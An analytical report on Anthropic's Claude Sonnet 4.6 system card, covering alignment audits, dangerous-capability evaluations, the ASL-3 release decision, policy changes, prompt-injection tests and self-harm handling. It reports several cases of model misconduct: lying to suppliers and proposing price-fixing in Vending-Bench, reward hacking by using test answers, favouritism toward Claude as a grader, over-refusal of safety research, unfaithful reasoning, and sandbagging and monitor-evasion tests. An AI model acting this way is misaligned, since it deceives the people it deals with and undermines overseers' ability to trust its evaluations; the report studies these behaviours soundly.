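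In another test, a user with medical trauma begged to know whether they were talking to a person. Sonnet 4.6 concluded in its private reasoning that it should stay in character, but then told the user that it was an AI. Anthropic counts this as a harmless case of unfaithful thinking, since the model behaved better than its reasoning implied. But it also shows that the reasoning doesn't always predict the action, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reading it.

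Sonnet 4.6 also tended to favor Claude and Anthropic. When Anthropic asked for stories about AI systems that discriminate, the model generally complied if the story was about a competitor's product. If the story was about Claude, it often refused or wrote one in which investigators found Claude unbiased. It sometimes refused to compile information about a fictional Anthropic decision that had been bad for safety, saying that the documents might be fake or the information might leak.

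This favoritism matters because Anthropic uses Claude models to grade other Claude models. To measure it, Anthropic asked models to score transcripts for safety and told them that each came from either Claude or another company's model. Sonnet 4.6 was noticeably more lenient toward transcripts attributed to Claude in three of four versions of the test, though less so than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5, the judge in the main audit, favored Claude by less than 0.2 points out of 10. That bias is too small to explain much of the audit's results, and it should affect all the Claude models in the audit about equally.

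The model was also more reluctant than Opus 4.6 to help with legitimate AI safety research, although it refused less often than the Claude 4.5 models. Safety researchers often have to ask for things that sound alarming, such as scenarios in which a model misbehaves, so a cautious model can hinder their work.

### A simulated year in business

The most vivid evidence of bad behavior came from Vending-Bench 2, a test by an outside company, Andon Labs, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers and bargain with them by email, manage stock and set prices. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs.

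Sonnet 4.6 finished with $7,204 at maximum effort and $6,625 at high effort, while Opus 4.6 finished with $8,018. An average run cost $265 with Sonnet at maximum effort and $682 with Opus, so Sonnet earned 90% as much for 39% of the cost. Both models made far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make.

The system prompt told the models to do "what it takes to maximize profits". Andon Labs reported that Sonnet 4.6 lied to suppliers and sometimes proposed price-fixing, an agreement among competitors not to undercut one another. It was far more aggressive than Sonnet 4.5 and about as aggressive as Opus 4.6, but it didn't go to the same extremes as Opus 4.6, such as deliberately lying to customers about refunds.

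The prompt's request for ruthlessness is a weak excuse for this behavior, even though no real person lost money. An employee given the same instruction would be expected to know that it doesn't cover fraud or price-fixing, and a business that deploys an AI agent needs it to observe the same limits. The result is also hard to reconcile with the record-low misalignment scores from the audit. The most likely reason for the difference is that the audit averages over hundreds of varied situations, while Vending-Bench applies one kind of pressure for a very long time. Anthropic acknowledges that its own tests of long competitive situations are limited and calls the outside result valuable.

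Anthropic suggests that aggression may be necessary to do well on the test. Results from later models partly support this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better and made less money, although it still joined price cartels. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were deceptive again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 invented a rival quote to pressure a supplier, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 did the same and broke 11 truces with competitors.

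### Could it have hidden its abilities?

All of these tests assume that the model isn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A model might sandbag on tests of dangerous abilities to avoid stricter safeguards. Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 search 1,000 random transcripts from those tests for signs of refusal, deliberate errors or thoughts of either. A researcher checked every transcript it flagged and found no explicit sandbagging.

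Anthropic also looked for unexplained declines in the model's abilities during training. Later versions did clearly worse than earlier ones on five of about 75 tasks, and Anthropic attributed all five declines to innocent causes, such as changes in the prompts.

Anthropic acknowledges that both checks could easily miss a model that underperformed subtly and never mentioned it in its reasoning. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it expects that a model that sandbagged consistently would sometimes reveal it in writing. It also didn't reward or penalize the content of Sonnet 4.6's reasoning during training, so the model had no direct incentive to leave such plans out. In a separate test of its ability to evade oversight, Sonnet 4.6 was less capable than Opus 4.6.

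### Welfare

Anthropic also scored the audit transcripts for traits that might matter to the model's welfare, if things can go well or badly for it. The scores cover what the model expresses, such as positive or negative emotion and its views of itself and its situation, so they can't show whether it feels anything.

Sonnet 4.6 was about as stable as Opus 4.6 and generally stayed calm under stress. It expressed slightly more negative emotion, but this was mild and rare, and mostly occurred when a user faced harm. When asked directly about its fears, it once expressed concern about its own impermanence. In rare cases, it also showed conflicted reasoning during training, and extreme, bliss-like behavior when the investigator let it do whatever it liked and sent it messages with no content.

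An informal experiment by Wyatt Walls, a user whom Mowshowitz quotes, is consistent with this. Walls tricked both Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 and then told them so. Sonnet 4.5 swore and blamed itself, while Sonnet 4.6 laughed it off. Sonnet 4.6 showed less guilt but was not less careful in this case, since it was also less willing to help write prompt injections (hidden malicious instructions for other AI systems).

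The biggest change was that Sonnet 4.6 talked about its situation more positively than other recent models did. It expressed trust in Anthropic even when discussing the retirement of old models or human control over AI. Anthropic suggests that new training to support Claude's "mental health" may be the reason. The training taught skills such as setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations.

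This explanation makes the result harder to interpret. A model's statements about its situation are evidence of its welfare only to the extent that they would be different if it were doing badly. Suppose a model that is doing well speaks positively 80% of the time, and one that is doing badly does so 40% of the time. Positive talk then doubles the odds that the model is doing well. If training raises those figures to 95% and 90%, the same talk raises the odds by only about 6%. Anthropic says the training may have contributed to the model's occasional, unexpectedly confident praise of Anthropic, which suggests that the training affected more than composure.

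The best reply is that the training, as Anthropic describes it, taught Claude ways of coping rather than a script. If Claude has anything like feelings, learning to cope might improve them, just as therapy can change both how people feel and how they talk. Leaving out this training would not make Claude's word more trustworthy, because the model would still talk about itself in ways it had picked up from human writing and the rest of its training.

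That is a good defense of the training, but a model that had become happier would still get the same score as one that had only learned to sound happier. To tell them apart, researchers would need evidence that the training didn't directly shape, perhaps from the model's internal activity, and Anthropic did no interpretability work on Sonnet 4.6.

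## Why was it released under ASL-3, and what risks did the safeguards leave?

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3 mainly because it had already released Opus 4.6 at that level, and Sonnet generally scored at or below Opus on tests of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 is a level in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules that ties a model's safeguards to the harm it could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, divides ASL-3 into two standards.

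The deployment standard requires Anthropic to show that the released system can withstand persistent attempts to misuse it to cause a catastrophe. This takes several layers of defense, testing by people who try to break them, monitoring, and quick fixes when someone gets past them. One important layer is a set of classifiers, AI filters that check users' messages and the model's responses and block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons.

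The security standard requires Anthropic to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most other attackers. It doesn't cover theft by a state program that specifically targets Anthropic, or by an employee with access to the systems that process the weights.

Three of the policy's thresholds mattered for Sonnet 4.6. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

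| Threshold | What the model could do | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Both ASL-3 standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program | Probably ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptably low |

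### The shorter assessment

The policy requires a full assessment only if a model is "notably more capable" than the last model that had one. A model meets that standard if it improves on risk-related tests by as much as four times the training computation would bring, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods have accumulated. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4.6 was not notably more capable than Opus 4.6, so it did a preliminary assessment instead.

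Anthropic ran automated tests on several versions of the model, including one without safety training, and used the best score from any of them. It ran no trials of how much the model helps people, and no sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic had given earlier models to government testers before release but didn't do so with Sonnet 4.6, again because it didn't regard it as a frontier model.

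The decision therefore rests on the claims that Sonnet 4.6 was no more capable than Opus 4.6 and that Opus 4.6 was below the next thresholds. The first claim holds with a few small exceptions. The second was uncertain. Anthropic wrote in the Opus card that it had "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about ruling out CBRN-4, partly because it had limited information about who might build such weapons and what help they would need. It also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6. A misaligned model could have influenced its own results this way, though Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous hidden goals.

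Sonnet 4.6's result depends on the Opus 4.6 result, so it can't be more certain. The comparison does support the narrower claim that Sonnet 4.6 gave any one user little dangerous ability beyond what Opus 4.6 already offered. But Sonnet 4.6 was the default for free users, so it made that ability available to more people.

### Biology: a summary that doesn't match the details

Anthropic used three automated biology tests for ASL-3 and two for ASL-4. Its summary says that Sonnet 4.6 passed the "rule-in" mark, the score that points to a need for ASL-3, on all three ASL-3 tests, and that it scored below earlier models on all the ASL-4 tests. The detailed results don't fully support either claim.

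Sonnet 4.6 passed two of the ASL-3 tests. It scored 0.84 and 0.89 on two long virology tasks, where the threshold was 0.80, and 39.7% on virology questions with images, where experts averaged 22.1%. The third test measures whether a model can get around the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use. The lower of its two thresholds requires success on all ten items, and Sonnet succeeded on three. Opus 4.6 succeeded on five, which Anthropic reported as not passing.

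On the first ASL-4 test, a set of creative biology questions, Sonnet 4.6 scored 59.3%, just below Opus 4.6 (60.3%) but above Opus 4.5 (52.4%) and Sonnet 4.5 (50.6%). The second test has six computational tasks, each with a rule-out threshold. If a model scores below the threshold, Anthropic takes it to lack the ability. According to the summary, Sonnet 4.6 didn't cross the threshold, but according to the detailed results, it crossed three of the six. Perhaps Anthropic meant that a model had to cross all six to count as crossing the threshold for the whole test.

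These discrepancies don't change the decision, because Anthropic was applying ASL-3 anyway and Sonnet still didn't outscore Opus 4.6 on the creative questions. But anyone who read only the summary would think Sonnet 4.6 was weaker at biology than Sonnet 4.5, when it did clearly better on one of the two harder tests. The discrepancies may be due to haste, since Anthropic calls the model "Sonnet Opus 4.6" in its conclusion on these weapons.

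The type of evidence is a bigger problem. Anthropic had already said in the Opus card that its automated ASL-4 biology tests were largely saturated, meaning scores were too high to help rule the threshold out. It had only these automated tests for Sonnet, while for Opus it also had studies with people. In one, participants who used the model did about twice as well as those who didn't, but experts judged no single plan likely to succeed. In another, the model still made errors that would have ruined the work.

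### AI research: the gray zone

For AI R&D-4, Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.6 six research tasks, and the model crossed the threshold on four.

| Task | Threshold | Sonnet 4.6 | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code for AI chips | 100 times faster | 222.5 times (best run) | Yes |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 16.5 times | Yes |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 | 18.7 (best run) | Yes |
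| Build software that helps a weaker model with a text-based task | Score of 0.9 | 0.925 (best run) | Yes |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or lower | 5.70 (best valid run) | No |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests | 67.3% | No |

Two forecasting runs beat the threshold, but Anthropic voided them after reading the transcripts. The model had used the test's answers to build or choose its forecasts. With automated scoring alone, five thresholds would have been counted as crossed. The cheating fits the model's record of reward hacking on impossible coding tasks.

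Anthropic also tested the model on 45 hard coding problems that it expected to take an engineer more than an hour each. Sonnet 4.6 solved an average of 21.7 over ten trials, just below the limit of 22.5 and slightly more than Opus 4.6 (21.2). Under the policy, a model that can't do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks is also below AI R&D-4. Anthropic didn't believe that the model met the threshold, but it didn't rely on the narrow margin on the coding problems, and wrote that it was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult".

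Anthropic based that belief largely on its assessment of Opus 4.6, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. At first, eleven said the model probably couldn't replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Three thought it likely could, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted those five, concluded that they had misread the question or changed their minds, and reported the result as none out of 16. It did not report a survey about Sonnet.

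Anthropic adopted both measures that AI R&D-4 requires without declaring that either model had crossed the threshold. It protected the weights under the ASL-3 security standard and published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of Anthropic or its users. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) noted that Anthropic rated this risk low but not negligible. Anthropic said it didn't want to rely only on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

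Sonnet 4.6 got a short supplement to that report. Anthropic argued that Sonnet was less capable, that similar training had probably given it similar alignment, and that the same monitoring applied. The monitoring argument depends partly on the model's thinking settings. In one test, the model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting an AI monitor. With adaptive thinking at high effort, it almost always revealed the task in its reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that settings with less thinking would modestly increase risk if a model this capable turned out to be misaligned.

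### Cyber: near the ceiling, with no threshold

The policy set no threshold for hacking ability and promised only to keep assessing it, so no test result could have forced stronger safeguards.

Sonnet 4.6 solved 45 of 49 hacking challenges, the same number as Opus 4.6 and ten more than Sonnet 4.5. On Cybench, a public set of challenges from hacking competitions, it solved an average of 90% in a single attempt and every challenge at least once in 30 attempts. Opus solved 93% in a single attempt. Because both models scored near the maximum, these results are weak evidence of which is more capable, which makes it hard to check the claim that Sonnet was no more dangerous than Opus in cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was working on harder tests and better monitoring.

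### The critics' case, and Anthropic's reasons

Most published criticism of this process was about Opus 4.6, but it also applies to Sonnet, which inherited the result. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that ASL-3 was the right level for Opus but argued that the process was "breaking down". The survey asked employees whether the model was more likely than not to be able to replace a researcher. Mowshowitz objected that even a 10% chance should count, because the point is to rule out that ability.

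Under Anthropic's policy, a full assessment only has to show that a model is "unlikely" to reach a threshold. But before releasing a model under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to confirm that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next set of thresholds, which is hard to do when it's unclear whether the model has reached them. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic took the required measures anyway. It couldn't do the same for CBRN-4, because it had never defined ASL-4.

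Others whom Mowshowitz quotes went further. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, called the reliance on a survey "totally against the spirit of the original RSP" and thought the original commitments would probably have required a pause in development. Chris Painter of METR argued more broadly that question-and-answer tests can hardly rule out any danger now, which leaves developers with quick surveys or slow, expensive trials.

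Anthropic (2026) conceded much of this a week after Sonnet's release, when it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. It said its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer studies haven't settled the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

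Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report, also from February, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low for Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) later found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, but Anthropic had relied on much the same reasoning to release Sonnet 4.6.

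### A new policy one week later

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the scheme on 24 February, seven days after Sonnet 4.6's release. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, and adds a discussion between reports if a new model is significantly more capable. It kept the existing ASL-3 protections but stopped defining higher levels in advance.

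Both of the thresholds that had caused trouble changed:

- **AI R&D-4** disappeared. The new research threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. This is a much higher bar than replacing a junior researcher.
- **CBRN-4** gave way to a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's own plan for models that reach it is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Stricter measures are now recommendations for the whole industry.

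Under the new policy, a gray zone around the old AI R&D-4 threshold no longer matters. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that a developer that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, note that Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably, because they preferred honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that people had made important decisions based on the old promises.

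It later emerged that one ASL-3 safeguard also had a gap when Sonnet 4.6 came out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

### Prompt injection

ASL-3 deals with catastrophic misuse, but customers faced more ordinary risks, such as prompt injection through the web pages, files and emails the model reads. Anthropic tested for this with an automated attacker that could refine its attack over up to 200 attempts. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with Anthropic's safeguards and extended thinking both on.

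| Setting | Model | One attempt | At least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Coding | Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 25% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 50% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 57% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 86% |

The 8% figure for computer use applies when an attacker plants one instruction that many people's agents come across. If a thousand agents encountered it, about 80 might obey. The 50% figure is the share of the attacker's goals that succeeded at least once, and it applies when someone can keep trying against a particular target.

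The weakness is also uneven across goals. All 200 attempts failed for half of the goals, but if every attempt had an independent 8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.92^200, or more than 99.9999%). The other half must therefore have been considerably easier than the 8% rate suggests.

The safeguards made no clear difference against an attacker given 200 attempts. The success rate was 43% without them, which was lower than with them. The percentages are all consistent with a test of just 14 goals, in which case the difference is a single goal. Against an attacker given one attempt, the safeguards cut the success rate from 12% to 8%.

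Sonnet 4.6 did much better in a separate test of web browsing, where attackers had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. They succeeded in two scenarios with the latest safeguards and in five without any. Against Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards, they succeeded in about half. Companies that let Sonnet 4.6 operate ordinary desktop software still have good reason to limit what it can access and to require approval for important actions.

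### Malicious requests in Claude Code

In single-message exchanges, Sonnet 4.6 responded safely to 99.4% of harmful requests whose intent had been disguised, and refused only 0.18% of harmless requests with elaborate justifications. Sonnet 4.5 had refused 8.5% of those harmless requests.

Sonnet 4.6 was less reliable in Claude Code, where it can use tools. Without added safeguards, it refused 79% of malicious requests, such as requests to write malware. Anthropic then added instructions to the system prompt and a reminder, each time the model opened a file, to consider whether the file was malicious. With these additions, the model refused 99.4% of malicious requests.

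The additions didn't make the model less useful. It completed 92% of legitimate but sensitive tasks with them and 89% without. But Sonnet 4.5 completed 98% with the same additions, so security professionals get less help from the newer model, especially with finding weaknesses in software. Developers who build their own coding agents without similar instructions are relying on a model that refuses only four in five malicious requests.

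### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 98% of Anthropic's extended test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's experts read the transcripts and found new problems that the grading criteria didn't cover. The model sometimes referred people to crisis services late or not at all, or suggested itself as an alternative to a helpline. It also sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help, and asked for details of injuries without a clinical reason.

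Anthropic responded by changing the claude.ai system prompt to have the model offer crisis resources without delay and avoid language that validates reluctance to seek help. After more testing, Anthropic found that the problems had fallen to about Sonnet 4.5's level. The app also shows a banner with local crisis services when it detects such a conversation.

Neither measure applies to products other companies build through the API. Anthropic encourages those developers to adopt its recommended wording, and advises any that serve minors, patients or people in crisis to run their own tests. A developer who saw only the 98% figure would have had little reason to think either step was necessary.
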